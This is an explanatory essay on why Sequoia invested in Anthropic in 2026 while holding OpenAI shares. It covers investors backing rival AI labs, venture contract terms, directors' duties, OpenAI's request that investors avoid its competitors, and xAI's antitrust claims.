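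Most news reports emphasised Sequoia's new leaders, and the timing supports that explanation. Clark had reported in November that Lin and Grady planned to focus more on AI, and by August 2026 Sequoia had announced roughly 20 AI investments since Botha's departure, according to Shopifreaks. It pursued the chip start-up Etched, which it had declined to back in 2023. The Information reported in *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* that Grady, Huang and Leone flew with one of Etched's founders and that Lin took a group of partners to inspect its chip designs. The Anthropic purchase was therefore part of a broader move into AI.

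But Anthropic had changed as well. Coatue, an Anthropic investor, reports in *Our continued partnership with Anthropic* that the company's run-rate revenue grew from $1 billion in January 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. The January 2026 reports put it at nearly $10 billion, which made the $350 billion valuation about 35 times revenue. When the round closed, the same valuation was only 25 times revenue. This partly answers Botha's question about whether growth could catch up with prices, although he asked about earnings and these figures are for revenue.

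In March 2023, Claude had only just gone on sale, so investors had almost no revenue to judge Anthropic by. Investing in 2026 was easier to justify but far less rewarding, because venture firms make their largest gains by investing before a company has much revenue.

Other investors' decisions suggest that Anthropic's growth mattered more than Sequoia's internal politics. Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was preparing to put more than $200 million into the same round, according to Bloomberg Law. Even Point Nine, which specialises in very young companies, took part, as it explained in *Why We Invested in Anthropic*. It got the opportunity after Anthropic bought one of its start-ups, Vercept. Sequoia's change of leaders cannot explain these other firms' decisions, but it may explain why Sequoia joined in February and not in an earlier round.

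Anthropic was also preparing to go public. The Decoder reported that it had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini and held early talks with banks about an IPO that could come in 2026. A high price is easier to accept when the wait for a return is short. A 50 per cent gain in one year is a far better annual return than tripling the money in ten years, which works out at under 12 per cent a year.

This would have mattered most to a firm that has to sell its shares and return the money by a fixed date. Sequoia had more freedom because in 2021 it had reorganised its American and European funds around an evergreen fund, which has no end date and can keep shares after a company lists. That fund had $20 billion and held publicly traded shares, according to Semafor's *Sequoia Capital’s enduring strength tested by VC evolution* (2025), so the firm was used to owning something that behaved like a stock.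 But if Sequoia had only wanted Anthropic stock, it could have waited for the IPO. It bought in February, betting that the shares would cost more by then.

Sequoia had reason to fear missing out on Anthropic. Botha had boasted in October that the firm was an early investor in 30 per cent of the companies that had sold or listed for at least $5 billion since 2011, and a firm with that reputation would find it embarrassing to own no stake in Anthropic. Its recent results were weaker. The evergreen fund earned 7.09 per cent a year from April 2022 to May 2026, less than the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to records that Shopifreaks cites from Utimco, a limited partner that manages money for the University of Texas. Botha himself liked to compare other venture firms' returns with those of an index fund.

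Sequoia had also tried and failed to buy a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic, the other leading lab, was raising more money than it had first planned and was willing to let Sequoia invest.

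## Why do investors now buy shares in several rival AI companies?

Investors buy shares in several labs mainly because they cannot tell which will do best and are afraid of missing it. The labs mostly let them, because they need more money than investors loyal to one company could supply. Owning several labs protects a venture firm from choosing the wrong one, but it does not raise the firm's expected return. This protection is also less useful to the firm's limited partners, who can spread their money without the firm's help.

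### How many investors own both

By September 2026 at least 95 investors had put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a tally by the data company PitchBook cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. They made up about 32 per cent of Anthropic's roughly 300 investors and about 41 per cent of OpenAI's roughly 230.

The tally includes people and funds that bought shares from employees or earlier investors on the secondary market. Destiny100, for example, bought its shares in both labs this way. Such a buyer may never have advised either company or promised it anything. The tally also counts a small fund the same as Amazon. It is therefore evidence that owning shares in both labs is common, but not that 95 venture firms dropped the old rule.

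PoweredByAI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026), a republished TechCrunch article, found at least a dozen direct investors in OpenAI among the backers Anthropic announced for its February round. Anthropic had named 37 leads, co-leads and significant investors, so about a third already owned part of its rival. Some were asset managers such as Fidelity and D1, which mostly buy listed stocks and routinely hold shares in competing companies. Funds affiliated with the asset manager BlackRock also joined, although a senior BlackRock executive, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on OpenAI's board.

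Sound Ventures was among the first firms to own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and had asked both chief executives for permission around 2023. Larger investors followed. MergerLinks (2024) lists Altimeter, Fidelity and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024, and The Information reports that Coatue joined a 2025 round. Most of the dates for Anthropic investments come from the company's announcements and KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. The table shows the earliest investment these reports mention, which may not be the firm's first.

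| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sound Ventures | By 2023 | About 2023 |
| Fidelity | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Altimeter | October 2024 | September 2025 |
| Coatue | 2025 | September 2025 |
| Iconiq | By February 2026 | September 2025 |
| MGX | October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Founders Fund | By February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Sequoia | 2021 | February 2026 |

Iconiq, an American investment firm, got its OpenAI stake after OpenAI bought Statsig, a start-up in Iconiq's portfolio, Bloomberg Law reported. Owning shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic was therefore not entirely its choice. MGX holds shares in both companies and in xAI.

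Andreessen Horowitz has backed OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a lab started by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Sequoia also invested in Safe Superintelligence in September 2024, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI is Redrawing VC Rules as Investors Hedge Bets Against Rival Startups*. Anthropic was therefore the fourth AI lab in Sequoia's portfolio.

Investors have also become more willing to back several similar start-ups that build on the labs' models. Sequoia backs three legal AI companies, Harvey, Crosby and Sandstone. Crosby's co-founder Ryan Daniels told Bloomberg that two companies compete if a customer of one no longer needs the other, and that Crosby and Harvey don't compete in this sense. By that definition, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for at least some customers.

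Andreessen Horowitz had more trouble with Abridge, which makes software that writes up doctors' notes. The firm had backed a competitor, Ambience Healthcare, several years before. Its growth fund invested in Abridge without the health care fund's approval, which caused controversy inside the firm. Co-founder Ben Horowitz later met Ambience's leaders to reassure them, and the firm co-led Ambience's next round. Hunter Walk of Homebrew had predicted this sort of case, saying that the rule against backing competitors would come to apply to a single fund but not a whole firm.

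### Suppliers that own shares

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic and sell them computing capacity or chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Google's stake in OpenAI is the least certain, because in February Bloomberg Law named only Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia among technology companies that had discussed investing in both.

Amazon and Google have a reason to invest that Sequoia lacks, because they also sell computing services to Anthropic. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $20 billion more, KSL reports, while Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon may therefore profit even if its Anthropic shares perform poorly. Google has committed up to $40 billion and provides Anthropic with both cloud services and AI chips. A supplier can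 profit from any growing lab, so it has little reason to back only one.

Anthropic projected that after its stock market listing Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of its shares and Google 13.7 per cent, far more than any venture firm reportedly holds. It described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic could hardly object on principle to a venture firm with a small stake in OpenAI when it had taken so much money from companies that sell their own AI.

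### Why the labs accept shared investors

No venture firm can supply a large part of the money that Anthropic and OpenAI raise. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion. Facebook, by comparison, raised $2.4 billion before it listed in 2012, and Uber raised roughly $20 billion before 2019. Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026 raised $65 billion, including $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier (Anthropic, 2026). At the start of that year, Andreessen Horowitz had raised more than $15 billion for all its funds, and $15 billion would have covered less than a quarter of the round.

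A lab that refused money from every investor in its rivals would lose many of the largest investments. OpenAI was trying to raise another $100 billion while Anthropic was closing its February 2026 round.

Venture firms have been raising more money to keep up. Founders Fund went back to its limited partners for a $6 billion fund within two years of its previous one, which it had never done in two decades, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI Stoke Brisk Pace of VC Fundraising*. The AI Corner's *Sarah Guo's Bet* estimates that four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo, took about 65 per cent of the record $300 billion that venture investors spent in the first quarter of 2026. A large firm that backed only one lab would have excluded itself from much of the market.

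The investors also matter less to the labs than early investors did to Facebook or Uber. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq each hold only 1 to 2 per cent of Anthropic, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital is the only outside investor on its board, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors, and Amazon and Google generally have no votes.

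A shareholder with 1 per cent and no board seat cannot steer the company and may not learn much about it. OpenAI gives certain financial data only to investors who have put in more than a set amount, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. One investor told TechCrunch that nobody sees harm in backing rivals any longer if the investor has no board seat. That view overlooks investors' rights to company information, but it fairly describes why so many firms feel free to invest in rivals.

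Investors also argue that the labs serve different markets, because OpenAI's ChatGPT is largely for consumers and Anthropic has concentrated on developers. This argument was stronger in 2023 than in 2026, because OpenAI has since been promoting its own tool for developers and Claude has become popular with consumers. Sequoia drew a similar distinction between Finix and Stripe, but changed its mind within weeks of announcing its investment in Finix.

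Labs can still choose their investors when demand for their shares is high. More than 20 venture firms rejected Anthropic's early pitch, according to Anjney Midha, one of its investors. But Dotan, Renbarger and Weber (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic was cracking down on investors who resold access to its shares through pooled funds. OpenAI asked investors in its 2024 round not to back Anthropic and several other rivals, though the request was not binding. A lab might have enforced such a preference when it needed a few billion dollars, but doing so is harder when it needs a hundred billion.

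### Funds built for a single deal

The labs accept shared investors because they need so much money, but this does not force a venture firm to invest in several of them. A firm that wants to back only one can raise extra money through a special purpose vehicle, a fund that pools money from several investors to buy shares in one company. Menlo Ventures and Thrive Capital both created such vehicles in 2024, and each continued to back only one of the rival labs.

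Menlo, a California firm that had backed Uber, led Anthropic's $750 million Series D round at an $18.4 billion valuation. Funding the whole round itself would have used more than half of the $1.35 billion it had recently announced raising to invest in AI. Instead, it raised about $500 million from outside investors through a special purpose vehicle and took the other $250 million from its own fund and insiders, according to The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a single $750 million vehicle, but the split is more likely, since Venture Capital Journal's *Menlo Ventures is raising $500m for Anthropic deal* gives the same figure for the outside money. Even with that outside money, Menlo's managing partner Shawn Carolan called the investment a "bet-the-firm moment".

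Thrive, Joshua Kushner's New York firm, started smaller, investing nearly $130 million in OpenAI in 2023 at a $29 billion valuation. In October that year it led a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, Fortune (2023) reported. According to The Information, it added a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) of less than $10 million to give its limited partners some extra OpenAI shares. While the employee share purchase was still under discussion, Clark explained in *The SPVs Behind Venture Capital's Biggest Bets* that if Thrive raised more money this way, its $2.5 billion growth fund would not have to carry a large part of the deal alone.

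Thrive used the method on a much larger scale when it led OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. Before the round closed, BTW Media put Thrive's contribution at $1.2 billion, from its own funds and a vehicle for smaller investors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record $6.6B funding round at $157B valuation* (2024) cited a Financial Times figure of $1.6 billion, including $750 million from Thrive's own funds. If the second report is right, other investors supplied slightly more than half of the $1.6 billion.

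A vehicle like this moves part of the risk from a firm's main fund, where every limited partner has to share it, to people who have chosen to take it. The investment is just as risky, but each limited partner can decide whether to put extra money into Anthropic, depending on whether they think it will beat OpenAI.

### Firms that chose one side

Thrive presented its loyalty to OpenAI as a strength. In 2025 Kushner replied to a chart of overlapping AI investments by calling his firm "serial monogamists". Thrive had been close to OpenAI for years. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, its chief operating officer called Kushner first, according to Fortune. In the 2024 round Thrive obtained an option to invest another $1 billion later at a valuation of $150 billion. OpenAI in turn took a stake in Thrive Holdings, a company Thrive had set up to buy businesses that could benefit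 from AI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) reported. Thrive would have been in a weaker position to ask for such benefits if it had also owned Anthropic shares, though nobody can say how much it would still have obtained.

Khosla Ventures, one of OpenAI's earliest backers, stayed out of Anthropic too. Its partner Ethan Choi told Bloomberg he was a "one-woman and one-LLM man", meaning he backs only one maker of large language models. He had some sympathy for firms that backed several, because he thought companies like these might not come along again in his lifetime, and said some had "lowered the bar for conflicts". The firm has, however, invested in four AI coding companies (Cognition, Replit, Lovable and Emergent), which its founder Vinod Khosla says are going after very different markets.

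Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, said that a firm that already owns shares in the winner "might get great returns" by investing in a competitor, but may ruin its relationship with the winner. Exclusivity is therefore most valuable to a firm like Menlo or Thrive, which led a round and hopes to be close to the company for years. Sequoia was never that close to OpenAI, so it risked less by backing a rival.

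Other investors see no disloyalty in owning rivals. Brad Gerstner, the founder of Altimeter, wrote on X in 2024 that great founders "win or lose on the field". He said he was happily invested in OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Google, and Altimeter later led Anthropic's Series H round alongside Sequoia. Sarah Guo's firm, Conviction, has put close to $1 billion into AI start-ups but has never owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

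### The case for buying several labs

To illustrate the financial argument, suppose an investor has $300 million and can buy shares in three labs. One will return six times the money invested in it and the other two will each return half, but the investor has no idea which is which.

If the investor picks one lab at random, there is a one-in-three chance of ending with $1.8 billion and a two-in-three chance of ending with $150 million. The average outcome is $700 million, or 2.33 times the original money. If the investor instead puts $100 million into each lab, the winner returns $600 million and the losers return $50 million each, which guarantees the same $700 million.

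Buying all three removes a two-in-three chance of losing half the money, without increasing the expected return. A venture firm has good reason to want that protection. A start-up fund may hold 30 companies and can withstand being wrong about most of them, whereas a firm that puts a billion dollars into one lab may be affected by the result for a decade.

The value of this protection depends on whether the AI market will have one big winner. Roy Luo, a partner at Iconiq, thinks there is room for both Anthropic and OpenAI but that "the number one will win disproportionately", according to *Anthropic's rise is giving some OpenAI investors second thoughts*. Akhil Gupta, co-founder of the Indian property company NoBroker, told Analytics India Magazine that there may be no single winner among the makers of AI models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* takes a similar view, as did the anonymous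 source who explained Sequoia's thinking in January.

These two views lead to different defences of Sequoia. If one lab takes most of the profit, owning shares in several protects an investor against missing the winner, but the conflict of interest is also at its worst, because the investor's best holding succeeds by defeating the others. The conflict is milder if several labs prosper together, but then there is less need to own several, since picking any one of them would have worked out reasonably well. An investor who claims both that the labs hardly compete and that it needs to own all of them in case one wins would need to explain how both can be true.

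### Where the argument fails

Spreading money across rival labs lowers the expected return for an investor who can pick winners better than chance. In the example, an investor with a 50% chance of picking the winning lab can expect 3.25 times the money from a single bet, compared with 2.33 times from buying shares in all three. The single bet loses half the money half the time, so a cautious investor might turn it down. But limited partners pay venture firms a fifth of the profit because they believe the firms can choose well.

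Menlo is the strongest example in favour of choosing one AI company over its rivals. It invested roughly $1 billion in Anthropic from 2023 onwards, and by June 2026 its stake was worth about $14 billion, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. But one success among many firms is weak evidence of skill, and at least 20 other firms also used their judgement when they rejected Anthropic's early pitch.

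An investor with good judgment also has to see something that other buyers have missed. In April 2026 Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which had invested in neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", after the browser company that led the early internet and then lost to Microsoft. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) reported his remark and a reply from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who said that investors still supported the company and that it had just raised $122 billion. By then, though, OpenAI's shares were trading at a discount on the secondary market and buyers were competing for Anthropic's, so an investor who agreed with Das would have had to pay a price for Anthropic that already reflected that possibility.

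An investor can also hold shares in several labs and still favour one. Iconiq had invested over $1 billion in Anthropic and held a smaller stake in OpenAI. "We picked," Luo said. Iconiq is one of the 95 shared investors PitchBook counted, but its returns depend much more on Anthropic than on OpenAI.

The example also assumes that one lab is bound to win. Owning all three does not protect an investor if something damages the whole industry. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that spending on AI collapses and every lab returns only a fifth of the money invested. In that case, an investor who bought all three loses 80 per cent, the same as one who bought a single lab. Including this risk lowers the expected return to 1.8 times the money invested.

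This is a realistic worry because the labs depend on some of the same suppliers and investors, and on businesses continuing to spend more on AI. Axios reported in June 2026 that some companies were reconsidering their AI budgets and looking at cheaper models. If many did so, revenue could fall at Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Botha's warning about concentrating venture money in a few expensive start-ups therefore applies to a firm invested in three labs almost as much as to a firm invested in one.

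Spreading money across rivals also doesn't protect an investor who pays too much. If all three labs in the example cost three times as much and their eventual value stays the same, the $300 million becomes $233 million. That loss is as certain as the gain was at the original prices. Sequoia turned down Anthropic when it was far cheaper, so spreading its money this way cost much more in 2026 than it would have a few years earlier.

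Limited partners may not need a single venture firm to invest in rival labs for them. A university endowment usually invests with several venture firms. If one owns shares in OpenAI and another owns shares in Anthropic, the endowment already has a stake in both, even if neither firm would back rivals. Once the labs are listed, the endowment can also buy their shares directly for a small fee. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic did so in November.

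Investing through a venture firm costs considerably more than owning the shares directly. In the example, buying shares in all three labs turns $300 million into $700 million. A venture firm that keeps a fifth of the $400 million profit takes $80 million, which leaves its limited partners with $620 million before yearly fees. If they had owned the shares directly, they would have kept nearly all of the $700 million.

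Most endowments could not have bought shares directly from Anthropic in 2023, or even in February 2026, so a venture firm that gets them shares before a large rise in price may well earn its fee. Investing through one firm that holds all three labs is also slightly cheaper than investing through three firms that hold one each. With three firms, the one that owned the winner would take a fifth of its $500 million profit, or $100 million, and the other two would refund nothing for their losses.

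Venture partners have a more personal reason to own shares in several labs, because a firm that misses the AI boom may struggle to raise its next fund. An endowment that invests in several venture firms can survive one of them missing it. Few large funds want to say "We missed both", as Karan Mehandru of the venture firm Madrona put it. Menlo, whose bet succeeded, raised $3 billion in June 2026, the most in its 50-year history.

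## What contracts and laws restrain an investor who backs two rivals?

American law does not forbid a venture firm from owning shares in two competitors, and the industry's standard contract expressly permits it. The main restraints concern what the investor does with confidential information and whether it has people on both boards. OpenAI set a stricter rule in 2024, telling certain investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made active investments in its rivals. It is not publicly known whether Sequoia lost access under that rule when it invested in Anthropic.

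### What the standard contract allows

An investor's rights in a private company come mostly from the contracts it signs when it buys shares. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American trade body for venture firms, publishes free templates for these contracts, the *Model Legal Documents*, which it calls "industry-embraced". The labs' contracts may differ, but the templates show what both sides would expect at the start of a negotiation.

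Under NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), a company sends its accounts to every "major investor", meaning one that holds more than an agreed number of shares. Yearly accounts are due within 180 days and quarterly accounts within 45. Some companies also agree to send monthly accounts. Major investors also receive the annual budget, which is more sensitive because it shows the company's plans. They may visit the company, read its books and question its executives, although the company can withhold trade secrets.

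A smaller shareholder may learn little about a company beyond what is publicly known, even if its shares are worth many millions of dollars. Once a quarter, it can ask how many shares the company has issued, which lets it calculate its percentage ownership. Delaware, where most large American start-ups are incorporated, gives shareholders a legal right to inspect a company's books for a proper purpose, but investors who sign the NVCA agreement waive that right until the company goes public.

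The template has optional wording that denies accounts and inspections to a "competitor". The definition excludes venture firms and other financial investors that hold less than 20 per cent of any competing company and have no right to choose any of its directors. The limit applies to the combined holdings of all a firm's funds. NVCA notes that most large venture funds expect a specific exemption. It advises more caution with strategic investors, which are companies that invest in businesses related to their own and may compete with them.

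In 2020 a Sequoia partner sat on Stripe's board. If Sequoia had a right to that seat, Finix could have treated the firm as a competitor under this definition and refused it the accounts, however few Stripe shares it owned. In 2026 Sequoia reportedly held about 1 per cent of Anthropic and had no seat on its board, so OpenAI could not have treated it as a competitor under the standard wording.

The definition's obvious weakness is that it depends on an investor's power over the rival and not on what the investor knows about it. A firm with 5 per cent of each of two competitors and no board seats is exempt at both, and may receive both companies' budgets.

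Such a firm still has to keep each company's budget confidential. Under the NVCA agreement, an investor may use a company's confidential information only to monitor its investment in that company or make decisions about it. A partner at a firm that owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore use OpenAI's monthly revenue figures to decide whether to sell OpenAI shares, but not to decide what to pay for Anthropic shares, even if the figures never left the firm.

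That part of the duty must be very hard to enforce. The partner could say that the decision rested on press reports or the firm's own research, both of which the agreement allows, and might not know which source had mattered. Fred Wilson doubted that partners at a venture firm could keep secrets from one another, and here a single partner would have to decide without using what they already knew. At Sequoia, Alfred Lin and Pat Grady had both led investments in OpenAI before they took charge of the firm and it invested in Anthropic.

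The duty also allows the investor to show the company's confidential information to a prospective buyer of the investor's shares who promises to keep it secret, and that buyer could be a rival. NVCA suggests in a footnote that the parties consider forbidding this.

The template favors the investor on loyalty. In a clause headed "Right to Conduct Activities", the company acknowledges that venture funds read many business plans, including some from its competitors. It agrees that a fund may invest in those competitors and gives up any claim against the fund for doing so. It also gives up claims over help that the fund's partners give a competitor, including as directors, even if that help does damage. The investors' rights agreement of the software company GitLab has a similar clause, according to Law Insider, a database of contracts.

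A founder who signs this agrees in writing that the old norm does not apply. Founders who want the investor not to back rivals have to negotiate for that, which Hunter Walk said those in a strong position sometimes did.

### Directors, shareholders and business opportunities

The clause does not excuse a breach of confidentiality or release directors from their duties to the company. A director of a Delaware company owes it care and loyalty, and must put its interests ahead of those of the venture firm that proposed them for the board. An ordinary shareholder owes no such loyalty and may vote or sell for selfish reasons. Only a controlling shareholder has comparable duties, and Sequoia was far from controlling either lab.

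Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that holding several directorships does not dilute a director's duty, so a person who sits on the boards of two rivals owes full loyalty to both. A director who knows that one company is about to cut its prices cannot warn its rival without betraying that company, or properly advise the rival while staying silent. The table shows the usual position under the NVCA agreement and Delaware law.

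| Position | What the person or firm normally sees | Duty to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Board papers and the company's books | Loyalty, care and confidentiality |
| Board observer | Board papers, unless the company withholds them | Confidentiality under a contract |
| Major investor | Regular accounts and the annual budget | Confidentiality under a contract |
| Smaller investor | The number of shares issued | Confidentiality under a contract |

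A company can exclude an observer from any part of a meeting that concerns a conflict of interest or could put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

Directors also may not take business opportunities that belong to the company. Suppose a director of a software company learns at a board meeting that a start-up is for sale. If the software company could afford the start-up and would want it, the director cannot simply pass the deal to their own venture firm. A venture partner who hears from hundreds of start-ups a year will meet many cases where it is unclear whether an opportunity belongs to the company.

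Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's General Corporation Law has let a company give up its claim to specified business opportunities, or whole classes of them, in advance. NVCA's model certificate of incorporation contains such a corporate opportunity waiver for investors and the directors they appoint, but it excludes opportunities offered to someone solely as a director of the company. Eldar found that venture firms invested more within the same industry after changes in the law like Delaware's, which suggests that the waivers matter in practice. The waivers do not allow a director to pass on the company's secrets.

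The waivers were probably irrelevant to Sequoia's purchase. Sequoia had no director at OpenAI, and Anthropic was selling a small stake in itself, which OpenAI could not have expected to buy.

### What OpenAI told its investors

In October 2024, while OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion, the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had asked investors not to fund its competitors. Press accounts named Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, the AI search company Perplexity, and Glean, which makes search software for businesses. Sequoia had already invested in xAI and Safe Superintelligence.

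Sam Altman was probably considering such a request at least a year and a half before OpenAI's 2024 round. In a message reproduced in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, he wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to invest in competitors, and that few companies ever could. The message has no date there, but it mentions a current board member who had co-founded another AI company, Inflection. This is evidently Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

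Altman gave his account of that round in a written declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He submitted it after lawyers for xAI, which had joined Musk in the suit, urged OpenAI at a hearing in early February 2025 to provide evidence. *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (Foretek, 2025) reports that he denied telling investors they could not invest in OpenAI if they also backed xAI. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE applied the declaration to Sequoia but wrongly described it as testimony at a trial in 2025, when the trial did not take place until 2026.

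The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) includes the declaration's main passage. Altman stated that neither he nor, to his knowledge, anyone else at OpenAI had made investment conditional on staying out of competitors. But he said OpenAI had told certain investors, who were to have continuing access to confidential information, that it would have to end this access if they made "non-passive investments" in its rivals. He said this protected sensitive information from misuse and that he understood it to be industry standard.

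The press reports and the declaration may both be accurate. Altman denied that there was a condition, but in that passage he did not deny that OpenAI had expressed a preference, and an investor who hopes for shares in the next round may treat the two much alike. xAI's chief financial officer said that one venture investor in OpenAI had declined to back xAI for this reason. That evidence is second-hand, and other investors were not deterred. Altimeter, Fidelity and MGX all took part in OpenAI's 2024 round and later bought shares in Anthropic.

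Altman was only partly right that the restriction was standard. Cutting off a competitor's access is a normal term, but NVCA's wording exempts an ordinary venture firm with a small stake in a rival and no board seat there, while OpenAI's rule could apply to that firm. How much stricter OpenAI's rule was depends on the meaning of "non-passive", which Altman did not explain in the passage the court quoted.

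### Applying the rule to Sequoia

Altman was describing investors who joined the October 2024 round and were to receive confidential information regularly. Sequoia may not have been one of them. Its first stake was small, and the size of its later purchases is unclear. OpenAI reportedly gave certain financial data only to its larger investors, so Sequoia may have had little or no access to lose.

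If Sequoia did have access, the next question is whether it made a non-passive investment in a competitor. Altman's wording seems to cover only investments made after the October round, which would exclude Sequoia's first investments in xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic is a competitor, so whether that investment counts would depend on how much influence and information Sequoia got with it.

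In February 2026, Sequoia had a good argument that it was a passive investor, because it did not lead the round and had no seat on Anthropic's board. The anonymous source's comparison with buying a stock also supports this argument. But investors often use "passive" to mean that a shareholder also has no access to confidential plans. If Sequoia obtained information rights at Anthropic, OpenAI could have argued that the investment was active from the start.

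The argument weakened in May, when Sequoia co-led Anthropic's next round and so probably saw more of its accounts. Sequoia still had no board seat, but it would have found it harder to claim it was only buying stock.

If OpenAI had decided that the investment was not passive, Sequoia would have lost its right to confidential information. Altman mentioned no other penalty, so Sequoia would have kept its OpenAI shares and any profit on them. OpenAI could also have left Sequoia out of later rounds without needing a special contract term.

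Losing the information would have done Sequoia little harm. It had bought only a fraction of the OpenAI shares it wanted, and the main harm would have been that it knew less about when to sell them. It might even have preferred not to receive OpenAI's plans, since nobody could then accuse it of using them at Anthropic. Neither company has announced what happened.

### Musk's claim of an investor boycott

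In their lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk and xAI argued that its investors had been too loyal to it, whereas founders usually complain that investors are not loyal enough. Sequoia owned shares in both xAI and OpenAI.

Musk filed this lawsuit in federal court in August 2024, mainly because OpenAI, which he had helped found and fund as a non-profit, was becoming a for-profit business. That November he added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant, and expanded the suit to 26 claims. On 29 November his lawyer, Toberoff (2024), asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply until the trial. Among other things, it would stop OpenAI and Microsoft from making or enforcing agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors.

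The claim relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they usually identify by studying the market and the agreement's actual effect on competition. This takes a great deal of evidence. Courts condemn a few practices without that study, including boycotts in which competitors agree to cut off a rival.

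xAI wanted the court to treat OpenAI's request as a boycott of this sort. It therefore had to show an agreement between companies at the same level of the market. OpenAI and Microsoft might have agreed to deprive xAI of money, for example, or the investors might have agreed among themselves to refuse it. If each investor had merely made its own separate promise to OpenAI, that would not have been enough.

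Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. xAI's main evidence was three newspaper articles, which she gave little weight because they were hearsay, and xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from any investor. She found no evidence that Microsoft had agreed to a boycott, and its large stake in OpenAI did not prove that it had. xAI had also raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so it could hardly show that it needed urgent protection. The judge removed Musk from the claim because any injury was to xAI, but she allowed xAI to continue with it.

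OpenAI defended exclusivity by arguing, as a traditional venture investor might, that experienced investors are more useful to a new business when they can see its sensitive information, and that a firm closely involved with a competitor could misuse that information. The US District Court for the Northern District of California did not decide whether this was true of OpenAI's investors, but noted that xAI had not answered the argument. The ruling established only that xAI had not produced enough evidence for an emergency order, not that OpenAI's conditions were lawful.

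The judge offered an early trial on the central claims about OpenAI's conversion and proposed putting the others on hold. She later set a jury trial for spring 2026 (Reuters, *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year*, 2025). The four claims set for trial against OpenAI were unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust, according to an OpenAI court filing (2026). None concerned investors' freedom to back rivals. Musk dropped the fraud claims shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026).

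On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

The verdict did not settle the boycott claim. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported that both sides had begun to consider a possible second phase on competition law, and thought the trial had made the claim no easier to prove. Witnesses had spent much of the three-week trial describing how fiercely AI companies compete, and the judge remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Musk's side then had to decide whether to continue.

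Dozens of investors have since owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so any boycott of OpenAI's rivals was not very effective. This also weakens the claim, though less so for xAI in October 2024, when some investors may have held back for a time.

### Limits on shareholdings and shared directors

The Clayton Act of 1914 deals more directly with investors who own parts of competing companies. Section 7 prohibits buying a company's shares if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", with no minimum percentage. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to the 23 per cent stake in General Motors that the chemical company du Pont had bought about forty years earlier.

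Section 7 has an exception for people who buy shares solely for investment, as long as they don't use the shares, by voting or otherwise, to reduce or try to reduce competition. A shareholder who starts out passive can therefore lose the exception through later conduct.

Sequoia seems to face little risk under section 7. With about 1 per cent of Anthropic and no board seat, it could not force the company to do anything. A challenger would need to explain how the purchase was likely to weaken competition, perhaps because Sequoia would pass one lab's plans to another or urge one to leave a market to the other. No public evidence suggests that it did either. Co-leading a funding round is more active than buying a listed stock, but giving a company money to help it compete is not an attempt to reduce competition.

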